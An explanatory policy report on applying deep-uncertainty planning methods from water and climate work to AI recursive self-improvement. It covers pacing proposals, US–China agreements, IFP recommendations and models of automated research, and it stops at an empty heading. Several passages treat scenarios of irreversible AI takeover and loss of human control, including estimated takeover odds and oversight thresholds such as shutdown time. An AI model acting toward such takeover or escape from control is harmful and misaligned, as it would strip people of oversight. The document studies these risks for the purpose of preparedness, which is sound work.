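# Planning for Recursive Self-Improvement with Robust Decision Methods for Deep Uncertainty

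## Recursive self-improvement and what deep uncertainty means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Researchers disagree about whether it will happen, how soon it could start and how fast it would go. Companies and governments may have to act before anyone settles these questions. Water and climate planners have faced similar decisions for years, and analysts have developed methods for choosing a plan without first agreeing on a forecast. Few people have applied these methods to AI so far.

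### Automation and self-improvement

AI companies already use their own models to help build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. It counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development (R&D) as automation, from an engineer asking a model to fix a bug to a laboratory in which AI systems drive the whole process. R&D here includes gathering data, devising training methods and designing chips, as well as writing code.

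Recursive self-improvement lies at the far end of that range. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the AI developer Anthropic, sets the threshold at a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. A company whose AI writes nearly all its code would still fall short if people chose which experiments to run and which results to trust. For the improvement to be recursive, the successor must also be able to do the same job.

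The definition of recursive self-improvement doesn't specify how fast it happens. Each generation might bring a smaller gain than the last, or might have to wait for chips and electricity. The fast version, in which the gains compound, is called an "intelligence explosion." The phrase comes from I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who wrote in 1964 that such an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once someone built a machine smarter than people.

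After decades as speculation about the future, recursive self-improvement now appears in company plans. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described recursive self-improvement, in a December 2025 blog post, as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

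By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, though people still chose most of the goals. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing around four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks this estimate is somewhat too high.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

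A motor insurer does not know which of its customers will crash next year, but it has long records of how many do, and from those it can work out a premium that covers the claims. This is ordinary risk, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are known well enough to calculate with. In their 2013 encyclopedia entry *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel date the modern distinction between risk and uncertainty to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 used "risk" for what people can calculate and "uncertainty" for the rest.

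After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that made the federal government bear part of the loss from a very large attack. In 2007, Congress had to decide whether to renew the law, and members wanted to know whether renewal would save taxpayers money. The answer depended on how likely a huge attack was and on how generously a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners, which could not be estimated from past claims.

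Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave this second kind of situation its usual definition in 2003, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American policy research institute RAND. Uncertainty is deep, on their account, when the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the right model of how the parts of the system affect one another
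- the probabilities to attach to the important quantities in that model
- the value to place on the possible outcomes

They took the phrase from a 2001 presentation in which the economist Kenneth Arrow described the position of climate policymakers. The words "cannot agree" matter because a group faces deep uncertainty when its members assign conflicting odds, even if each member is confident in their own.

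Water planners have since added a fourth element. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* includes cases where people make decisions over time while interacting with the system, so nobody can judge one decision apart from the others. This fits AI, where a company's choice to speed up or hold back changes the conditions its rivals and regulators face when they next decide.

Uncertainty comes in degrees, and Walker and colleagues place five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance.

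| Level | What the planner knows about the future | What that looks like in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is clear enough, though not certain | Small changes to a model's inputs, to check that the answer holds |
| 2 | Several futures are possible, with known probabilities | A forecast with a confidence interval |
| 3 | Several futures are possible, and the planner can rank them by likelihood but not put numbers on them | Three projections of air travel, one for each assumption about economic growth, in order of likelihood |
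| 4 | Many futures are plausible, and nobody can rank them or agree on a ranking | Analysts struggle to choose a model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes |
| 5 | Only that the future is unknown | Surprises such as the 2011 earthquake in Japan and the failures of supply that followed |

Levels 4 and 5 are the levels of deep uncertainty. Some later texts use a four-level scale and call them 4a and 4b, so the numbering varies between sources.

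### Predict, then act

Most quantitative policy advice starts with a forecast. In a slide presentation, Lempert summarizes this approach, called "predict, then act", as three questions: what will future conditions be, what is the best near-term decision, and how sensitive is that decision to the conditions? The approach works when the forecast is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise, according to *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), it tends to end in gridlock or overconfidence. Participants either argue about the projections and never get to the solutions, or settle on a solution that fails when events depart from the projection.

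The habit is partly a legacy of weak computers. Statisticians and operations researchers developed many of the standard tools in the 1950s, when reducing everything known about the future to a few best estimates kept the calculations manageable. By 2003 computing was cheap, and the RAND study argued that analysts no longer had to accept the brittleness that came with this shortcut. A policy tuned to one best guess may do badly if the guess is a little off.

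The alternative reverses the order by starting with a plan, often the one planners already have. Analysts then run a model of the system hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different future, meaning a complete set of assumptions about everything the planners do not control. They look for what separates the futures in which the plan meets its goals from those in which it fails. Then the planners revise the plan and the analysts test it again. They are looking for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures even if it is best in none of them. Nobody has to believe any single run, because a run shows only what would follow if its assumptions were true.

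RAND's analysts did this for the terrorism insurance law. They ran a model with 17 uncertain quantities over thousands of combinations of values. Two quantities best separated the cases where the law saved taxpayers money from those where it did not. One was the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of September 11. The other was the share of uninsured losses that Congress would choose to cover. Renewal saved money across most of that range.

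The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had reached the opposite conclusion. Their method required a single assumption about how much compensation future Congresses would provide, and they assumed none. Almost any other figure would have reversed their result. Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis played a significant part in the debate, though they are describing their own institution's work.

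### Why water and climate planners changed their method

Water agencies plan decades ahead and have to justify the spending to the people who pay for it. As of 2013, the best normal practice was to test a plan against a handful of scenarios at most and then treat it as fixed. Many managers knew that a flexible plan would be safer, but they lacked a way to build one that still looked rigorous to their constituents. Climate change made this harder, because experts dispute whether anyone can derive reliable probabilities for a region's future climate.

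Lempert and colleagues' most detailed case is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on using 75 percent more groundwater and six times as much additional recycled water as the region then used in total, and it left out climate change. RAND's analysts tested the plan to 2030 in 200 futures that varied the climate, the agency's success in carrying out the plan, and social and economic conditions. In about 120 of them, the plan's total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate, which the agency counted as a failure.

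Costs were high only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by a tenth or more, less of the rain soaked into the aquifers, and climate change cut imported water by more than expected. The analysts then kept the plan's first steps but had the agency check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it passed a set threshold. This cut the number of high-cost futures to about 30. The agency chose a version that added some early investment in recycling and in storing water for dry years, which cut the number to 25.

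These are counts of simulated cases, so they measure how the plan performs under the analysts' range of assumptions, not how the region's water supply has actually fared. Political support is easier to observe, and ratepayers backed the revised plan whether or not they doubted climate change, since supporting it did not commit them to any view of the climate.

Several methods now share this approach, under the general name of decision making under deep uncertainty. Much of it grew out of RAND, where James Dewar's earlier Assumption-Based Planning had taught planners to look for the beliefs on which a plan depends. The 2003 study was a first full demonstration for a very long-term problem, global sustainable development. Its authors tried and rejected a series of strategies before arriving at one that set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy every year to reach them, within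 limits on cost. It held up well under four different sets of values for judging the outcomes. Four methods recur in what follows:

- Exploratory modelling means running a model many times under different assumptions to see what follows from each, without treating any run as a prediction.
- Robust Decision Making uses such runs to find where a proposed policy fails, and then to improve it and compare it with the alternatives.
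- Dynamic Adaptive Planning produces a first plan together with a monitoring programme and responses, prepared in advance, for when a monitored quantity reaches a set value.
- Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways maps the sequences of policies open to a planner, and marks the conditions under which each policy would stop working and another would have to take over.

RAND applies Robust Decision Making to water, energy and coastal protection. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) suggests how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could make more use of such methods in its current round of assessments.

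The case for these methods now concerns public trust in experts as well as technique. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) concludes from the growth of human activity over the past 75 years, and its effects on the planet, that some kind of transformation of society is now inevitable. Lempert argues that experts who offer predictions in such a period are sure to be surprised, and can lose the public's trust as a result. He recommends that they work with several models at once and develop solutions with the people affected. In a later essay, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), Lempert includes disruptive new technologies among the products of the same decades of growth.

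### Is self-improvement deeply uncertain?

The CSET workshop supplies the best evidence that recursive self-improvement is deeply uncertain, because its participants disagreed on all three parts of the RAND definition. Those with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people in every domain, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still lagged behind people in some important areas. Participants also had different models of how automation feeds back into research, some implying runaway acceleration and others a stall. They diverged widely on how likely the extreme outcomes were and on how high those outcomes should rank among the harms from AI.

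Toner and colleagues doubt that more data will narrow this gap as it normally would, because each side's assumptions let it explain away evidence against its view. When they wrote, for example, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software around the model and predicts a rapid catch-up once the tools improve. When AI takes over a new set of research tasks, those who expect fast progress see a step towards automating the rest, and those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check. If no bottleneck has appeared so far, there may be none, or research may not have reached it yet, and the two cases look the same to people at the time.

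A similar disagreement arose in June 2026, when Anthropic cited the fact that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's code as part of its evidence that AI development was speeding up and might eventually run itself. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University interviewed for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, took the code figures to mean that the technology was helpful, but saw no "great leap". A higher percentage would not settle the disagreement, because it would fit his interpretation about as well as Anthropic's.

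People do, however, make probabilistic forecasts of AI. Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers for such probabilities in a 2016 survey and published the results in 2017. Ajeya Cotra published a probability distribution over arrival dates for transformative AI in 2020, and many others have followed. Standard decision analysis does not require probabilities to come from long records. A probability can express a degree of belief, and when experts disagree, a decision-maker can weight and combine their probabilities and revise the result as evidence comes in.

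Leaving out probabilities also has drawbacks. Readers will supply their own, which will probably be worse. Climate scientists have raised this objection to scenarios without probabilities for years. Planners also still have to judge likelihood, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to test.

These are good arguments, and they are strongest over short periods. The length of software task that AI can complete has grown on a fairly regular trend, and a regulator planning next year's staffing should take it into account. But Anthropic reports that the doubling time has already shortened from about seven months to about four, so a forecaster who had simply extended the earlier trend would have underestimated progress. Longer-range forecasts depend more on which model of the feedback is right, and averaging the experts' numbers hides that dependence.

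Informed people disagree about which row of the table the question belongs in. A forecaster who publishes odds treats it as Level 2. Anthropic's view fits Level 3, because it describes three futures and in effect ranks them. It thinks a stall is unlikely, compounding gains with people still setting the direction are most likely, and full recursive self-improvement is plausible. The spread of opinion at the workshop was Level 4.

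Level 2 may be a fair description for one person deciding alone with settled beliefs. But decisions about recursive self-improvement mostly involve rival companies, regulators and several governments, and their disagreement is part of the problem to be solved. That disagreement is enough to make the uncertainty deep under the 2003 definition.

Planners can still use forecasts of AI progress, much as analysts used a commercial firm's estimate of the likelihood of attack in the terrorism insurance study. They started from the estimate, then tested how far wrong it would have to be before their conclusion changed. The workshop also came close to the kind of agreement these methods seek. Its participants could not settle the odds of an intelligence explosion, but they broadly agreed that one was possible and that it warranted preparation now.

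### How far anyone has applied the methods to AI

Direct applications of these methods are scarce. A project proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 reports that its author had seen no computational exploratory modelling in AI governance, despite a growing number of scenarios and forecasts. Other work from the same year argues for these methods or similar ones. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making by name. It argues that companies' own safety policies, which set conditions for releasing a model, can control what a single company does but lack shared triggers, outside indicators to watch and responses that the parties have committed to in advance. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that sound governance by government agencies cannot rest on one forecast of AI progress to 2030.

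Legal scholarship has moved in the same direction. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* proposes that regulators use adaptive rules by default for new technologies, because regulators know little at the start, the technology keeps changing, and people react to the rules. For AI R&D automation, the think tank IFP has proposed measures including disclosure by companies and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such measures could be stress-tested as candidate policies.

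The closest thing to a stress test in regular use relies on people instead of a computer model. Rich Girven describes 52 runs of two-hour tabletop exercises based on nine crises involving artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Policymakers, researchers and industry leaders played for more than 1,400 hours in total. The exercises were meant to improve preparedness rather than predict events, and the players' hesitations can reveal gaps that no model would contain. Nine crises are a small sample of what might happen. An exploratory model can cover thousands of futures, but only along the dimensions its builders thought to include.

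## Framing the decision

An exploratory model can only test what its builders put into it, so Robust Decision Making begins by sorting the problem into parts. Lempert and colleagues used four letters for this in their 2003 RAND study, and analysts still call the result the XLRM frame:

- X is the outside uncertainties, which affect the outcome but which the decision-maker does not control.
- L is the policy levers, the actions the decision-maker could take.
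- R is the relationships through which levers and uncertainties produce outcomes. In practice this is the computer model.
- M is the measures of success, the outcomes people care about in a form that a model can report.

In symbols, M = R(X, L). Each future is one setting of X, each policy is one choice of L, and R uses the two to calculate M, the score on each measure. Testing five policies in 200 futures therefore takes 1,000 runs. In the terrorism insurance study, L was the choice to renew the law or let it lapse, and M was the cost to taxpayers.

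The frame also has a place for disagreements. Analysts vary disputed numbers under X. When people disagree about how the system works, analysts build more than one version of R and run them all.

### A government's version

For the US government, a first attempt might look like this:

| Part | A government facing automated AI research |
|---|---|
| X | How strongly automation speeds up further research; whether chips or data become the limit; how hard it is to make AI systems do what their developers intend; how fast Chinese companies would catch up if American ones slowed |
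| L | Disclosure laws; a larger AI agency; rules on how companies use their computing power; limits on which models may do AI research; export controls on chips; an agreement with China; waiting |
| R | More computing power for research brings faster progress; faster progress leaves less time to test each model; rivals learn from the leader's models |
| M | Catastrophe avoided; human oversight kept; power not concentrated; benefits not delayed |

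Most of the argument is about X, the uncertainties outside the planner's control. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* reduces them to two questions: whether automated research brings fast or gradual progress, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Two questions are about as many as a reader can keep in mind, but a computer can vary far more, and "fast or gradual" combines several causes. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) give four reasons why automation might not speed up progress. Computing power or data could run short, each advance could take more effort than the last, and gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. These need separate entries, because a shortage of chips might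 ease as new factories open, whereas diminishing returns would not.

Whether something belongs under X or L depends on who is deciding. For an AI company, government rules and the behaviour of rivals move to X. The company's levers are how much computing power it gives to safety research, which models it lets work on their successors, and what it releases or publishes. It can also negotiate with its competitors. In September 2026, lawmakers responsible for three state AI safety laws called on all the leading laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

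A company also needs to know what its rivals would do if it stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the usual view, that everyone may be safer if they slow together but whoever slows alone loses. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, disagrees because he thinks the danger is now great enough that stopping alone is rational, and that one company stopping makes it easier for others to follow. A company could test its options under both of these versions of R.

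A group of states has levers that no single government has. The pace of Chinese research is an outside uncertainty for Washington, but the United States and China could partly control it together. They would then face uncertainty about whether their agreement would last and whether anyone was cheating. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a co-author of one such proposal, puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 percent, and the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement at around 20 percent. Both estimates would go under X, as ranges.

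### From goals to minimum levels

Nobody can tell whether a policy has met a goal such as "avoid catastrophe" until someone attaches a level to it. The levels in this table are invented, to show what the result might look like:

| Goal | What to measure | Minimum acceptable level (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoided | Chance that AI systems irreversibly take control by 2040 | No more than 1 percent |
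| Oversight kept | Time the government needs to shut down a company's most advanced models | Never more than a day |
| Power not concentrated | Gap between a company's best internal model and the best one the public can use | No more than six months |
| Benefits not delayed | Yearly improvement in the models the public can use | No less than in 2026 |

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes forecasts and scenarios, attempted the first of these in *How to pace the US frontier*. Its example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Its staff assumed that it would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75 percent, and guessed that regulation could cut it to around 40 percent while the United States stayed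 ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1 percent monthly risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 percent.

The staff call this limit, a 40 percent chance of losing control of the world, enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours. Many people would refuse to accept the limit, but writing it as a number at least makes the risk clear to them.

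The same proposal suggests oversight thresholds that observers might recognize in time to act, such as when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre. A threshold of a billion deaths would be easier to agree on, but by then governments might have lost the power to respond.

With minimum levels, the parties also don't have to agree on weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that policy A delays the benefits of AI by two years and carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, while policy B causes no delay and carries a 5 percent risk. To combine delay and risk into one score, someone has to decide how much delay to accept for each percentage point of risk removed. A scores higher than B only if the answer is more than eight months. A patient waiting for a cure and a researcher worried about extinction are unlikely to agree on that figure. But if both can accept a delay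 of up to three years and a risk of up to 3 percent, they can agree that A is acceptable and B is not without settling that figure.

Choosing the levels still requires value judgements. A party that cares only about speed could demand a level that no cautious policy would meet. Analysts can handle this by testing each policy against every party's levels, much as the 2003 RAND study tested its strategy under four sets of values. If no policy meets all the levels, the parties have to trade one goal against another, but they will know how large the shortfall is and in which futures it occurs.

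### What governments and companies could do

Several proposals for L appeared in the summer of 2026. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their request would add a lever for later use.

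The statement does not define pacing, but Fist and colleagues offer an "if-then" definition. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research and into other work, which could include spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Progress under such pacing might still be much faster than it is today.

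Their 23 recommendations are meant to prepare for that possibility without committing anyone to it. The report's subtitle calls them "low-regret", and each has to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
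- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

| Area | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Congress requires companies to report incidents |
| Government capacity | 3 | Congress expands the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Risk strategy | 1 | CAISI writes guidelines for a period of very rapid progress |
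| Verification | 6 | Government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre |
| Resilience | 2 | Agencies invest in defences against cyberattacks and pandemics |
| American lead | 7 | Congress closes gaps in the controls on chip exports |
| International cooperation | 2 | The United States and China develop joint guidelines |

The AI Futures Project would go further. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion and inspect each other's data centres to verify compliance. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The agreement delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability, then hold it for some years at about the level of the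 best human experts. Companies would have to publish their research methods. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could ensure the other's were destroyed if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that the team puts the odds of anything like this happening at 5 to 20 percent.

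Since an agreement may never come, the project has also drafted what it describes as tentative rules that the United States could adopt alone. Under one option, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Under another, a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The simplest option is a temporary pause, and the most elaborate is the monthly risk limit.

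The nine-month delay has an unusual advantage when people disagree about the future. Working with an old model slows a company's research only a little if models barely improve in nine months, but a great deal if they improve enormously. The rule therefore slows research mainly in the futures where the danger is greatest, and the AI Futures Project expects that sceptics of rapid self-improvement might accept it for that reason. Fixed shares of computing power, by contrast, gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when the project's staff think extra time is worth least.

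At the strict end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances. It would limit the size of training runs and restrict some research, but leave today's AI applications available.

### The case against slowing

The most common objection to slowing down is China. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months. But it thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so China would need about a year to catch up if American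 companies stopped. On that estimate, the United States could slow down briefly without losing its lead, but not for long. The catch-up time belongs under X, so that analysts can test how short it would have to be for pacing to make matters worse.

Slowing could also have serious downsides. Fist and colleagues warn that it might delay economic growth and cures for diseases. According to Axios, about 40 percent of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of Americans' wealth is in those shares. Other critics doubt the motives of the companies asking for help. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as saying that the companies "could just stop." It also reports the suspicion that established firms want rules that keep newcomers out.

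In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, opposed a different policy option, setting government safety standards for AI companies at that stage. Ball doubted that officials could design the standards well and thought that trying would probably make safety worse. Ball preferred to have private organizations audit whether companies follow their own safety plans. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball defended reactive government more generally, arguing that in a democracy the public is supposed to move first.

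Ball still does not oppose pacing. Ball signed the July statement, now works at OpenAI and has warned that people could lose control of AI if nobody acts. According to Ball, most of the signatories Ball knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Someone can therefore support the tools for pacing and still oppose rules officials write in advance. A frame that lists only "regulate" and "do not regulate" omits that position.

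Some of the strongest warnings about slowing AI development come from people who favour it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives its author's odds of a great future: 95 percent with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 percent with a crude one that only caps computing power, and 20 percent with none. These are one person's judgements, but if they are right, how a slowdown is run matters more than whether there is one. The author thinks a slowdown that comes too early or is poorly governed could leave the world worse off, because it might use up political support and the leading companies' head start without making AI any safer. An analyst should therefore enter the well-run and badly run versions as separate policies, or include the quality of government as an uncertainty under X.

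### Two low-regret measures

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there, so a low-regret measure should do nearly as well as the best policy in every future tested. One of IFP's 23 measures is for Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America. If AI stays useful and controllable, few people would regret this except some who live near the data centres. If progress stalls, investors might have buildings they cannot fill, and electricity customers might have to pay part of the bill for the power lines.

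The regret could be much larger if automated research took off. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why in its criticism of a different proposal, Plan A. Under that plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while an agreement holds back software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year with the computing power of 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

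American data centres alone would not multiply the world's computing power a hundredfold, but even a doubling would, at the same rate, cut a year-long explosion to between seven and eight months. Safety researchers, regulators and, if control failed, everyone else would regret it because they needed the lost months.

Spare computing power, however, lets developers use safer but less efficient kinds of AI, which is why Plan A calls for more of it while an agreement holds. Fist and colleagues also hope that a larger American lead would give the country time to manage the risks. Both arguments depend on someone using the extra capacity or time for safety. The third IFP criterion doesn't test for this, because it covers only a measure's downsides if the risks prove unlikely. Data centres do well in those futures but have their worst results when the risks are real.

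The label better fits the recommendation to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. If self-improvement stalls, taxpayers lose at most that sum and still get an agency that understands AI. If self-improvement is fast, the likely regret is that the budget was too small. The Institute for Progress calls the $84 million a minimum and expects managing a real emergency to cost far more.

The worst future for the CAISI recommendation is one in which an administration misuses the agency. The recommendation would also place CAISI staff inside AI companies and give the agency direct access to senior officials. In mid-2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another, with few rules and little transparency, according to Nolan. A better-informed agency might prevent clumsy decisions like these, or it might help an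 administration punish a company it disliked. In the second case, that company and its customers would regret the measure, and the money spent on it would hardly matter. A test of the proposal should therefore include futures in which the government behaves badly.

### How framing goes wrong

The most common mistake is to include too few options. Public debate tends to focus on two, pausing and racing. The AI Futures Project lists eight things a rule could act on, from computing power to the publication of research. It also lists four ways of applying pressure, such as minimum shares or taxes, and three possible authorities: the US government, the companies themselves or an international body. That makes 96 combinations, not counting the choice of auditor. Many would make no sense, but that still leaves far more than two options.

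Reversing an existing proposal can produce promising options. Plan A restrains software and lets computing power grow. Forethought leans towards starting with the reverse, a halt to new chips and data centres while software advances slowly, arguing that this keeps choices open. If restraining hardware proved to be a mistake, companies could still build data centres later, but few governments would willingly destroy data centres they already had. A good frame would include both versions. It would also include the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's proposal, quoted by Mowshowitz, for an industry body with a narrow exemption from competition law that could coordinate delays among its members.

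A frame's measures of success can also decide the argument in advance. Scoring policies by the size of the American lead over China assumes that the leader will be able to control what it builds. Scoring them by the length of the delay assumes that delay is useful, which even Plan A questions, suggesting that five well-used years could be worth more than ten wasted ones. The monthly risk limit of 1 percent has a similar weakness, because it assumes an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of disaster. Anyone who expects progress to level off has no reason to accept it.

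Speed is the measure most likely to cause confusion. Mowshowitz observes that people who signed the July statement mostly want AI to progress at least as fast as the statement's opponents do. The opponents expect moderate progress and don't want anyone to slow it, while the signatories expect an explosion and want to slow it to a pace that would still be very fast. A policy that allowed AI to improve at twice the 2026 rate would be a speed-up compared with 2026 but a drastic slowdown compared with an explosion. Measuring speed against the 2026 rate avoids this confusion because both sides can observe that rate without accepting the other's forecast.

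The last mistake is to leave out people the decision affects. Employees of AI companies wrote the July statement, and American researchers wrote most of the proposals that followed. In Plan A, countries other than the United States and China eventually join as something close to non-voting observers. Residents who object to data centres, small AI developers and people waiting for medical treatments would each add something to the frame, possibly measures as well as levers. In Plan A's scenario, Americans live comfortably on a state dividend by 2036, and only 8 percent have paid work. None of the four goals in the government's table covers employment, so a policy could meet all four and still leave almost everyone without a job.

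## Modelling self-improvement to explore futures

Experiments have not confirmed any model of recursive self-improvement, and experts disagree about which equations belong in R, the model in the XLRM frame. Analysts can still learn a good deal by using such models to find out what different assumptions imply.

### Two uses for a model

Engineers can trust a digital wind tunnel because physical tests have confirmed its predictions, but policy models are rarely tested this way. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), Steven Bankes, who later co-wrote RAND's 2003 study, pointed out that nobody can stage World War III several times to settle a question about combat. He thought many modelling projects failed because people built the models as if they could predict.

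RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), also by Bankes, made the distinction between consolidative and exploratory models standard. A consolidative model combines what people know about a system into a stand-in for it, which is used to predict the system's behaviour. An exploratory model is used to run computational experiments, which give information about the model's assumptions rather than about the world.

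Predictive and exploratory models should be built differently. Extra detail can improve a predictive model because someone can check whether the predictions got better. Without that check, extra detail only makes a model look realistic. Bankes imagines military experts who build a combat simulation with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. Its operators can run only a few cases and struggle to explain the results. The project eventually collapses, and work on a successor begins immediately. An exploratory model can be small because analysts need it for only one question, and they can use several models that contradict one another.

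Analysts use these models to build arguments. For example, they might test a policy with every disadvantage they can think of and find that it still meets its goals. The policy should then succeed in milder cases too, and analysts can argue this without estimating how likely any of those cases is. Bankes compared the computer to a blackboard: it helps people work through the details, but using it is no reason to believe the conclusion.

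### Four pictures of automated research

Toner and colleagues describe four pictures of automation behind the disagreements at the CSET workshop.

| Picture | What happens as AI takes over research | What a model of it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | The boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold and then a thousandfold | A feedback loop stronger than diminishing returns |
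| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but each advance contributes too little to the next | The same loop, weaker than diminishing returns |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding, and the remaining tasks set the pace | A set of tasks that only people can do |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work from people | A process that creates new human tasks |

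One equation can produce both the explosion and the fizzle scenarios, depending on its parameter values, but the other two scenarios need different equations. An analyst who only varies the parameters of the first equation will never produce a world in which research moves very fast and people remain central to it.

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, limits how much automating part of the research process can speed up the whole. If AI makes 90 percent of research work instantaneous and people still have to do the other 10 percent at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster. At 99 percent, the limit is a hundred times.

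These limits assume that research needs every task in fixed proportions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relaxes this assumption by letting more of one kind of work partly make up for a shortage of another. With the degree of flexibility the paper assumes, automating 90 percent of tasks raises the limit to about 370 times the output of people working alone, provided there is enough computing power to run the AI researchers. Observing that AI can do 90 percent of the work is therefore compatible with very different speeds of research.

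Tadepalli's model also shows a possibility that the four pictures leave out, in which an explosion happens even though the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. For this to happen, AI must gain the ability to do new tasks fast enough, and its running costs must also fall fast enough. Progress on one can't replace progress on the other. If AI is cheap but can't do the remaining tasks, work is held up until people do them. If AI can do everything but is expensive to run, a fixed stock of chips can't run enough of it.

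### The growth equation

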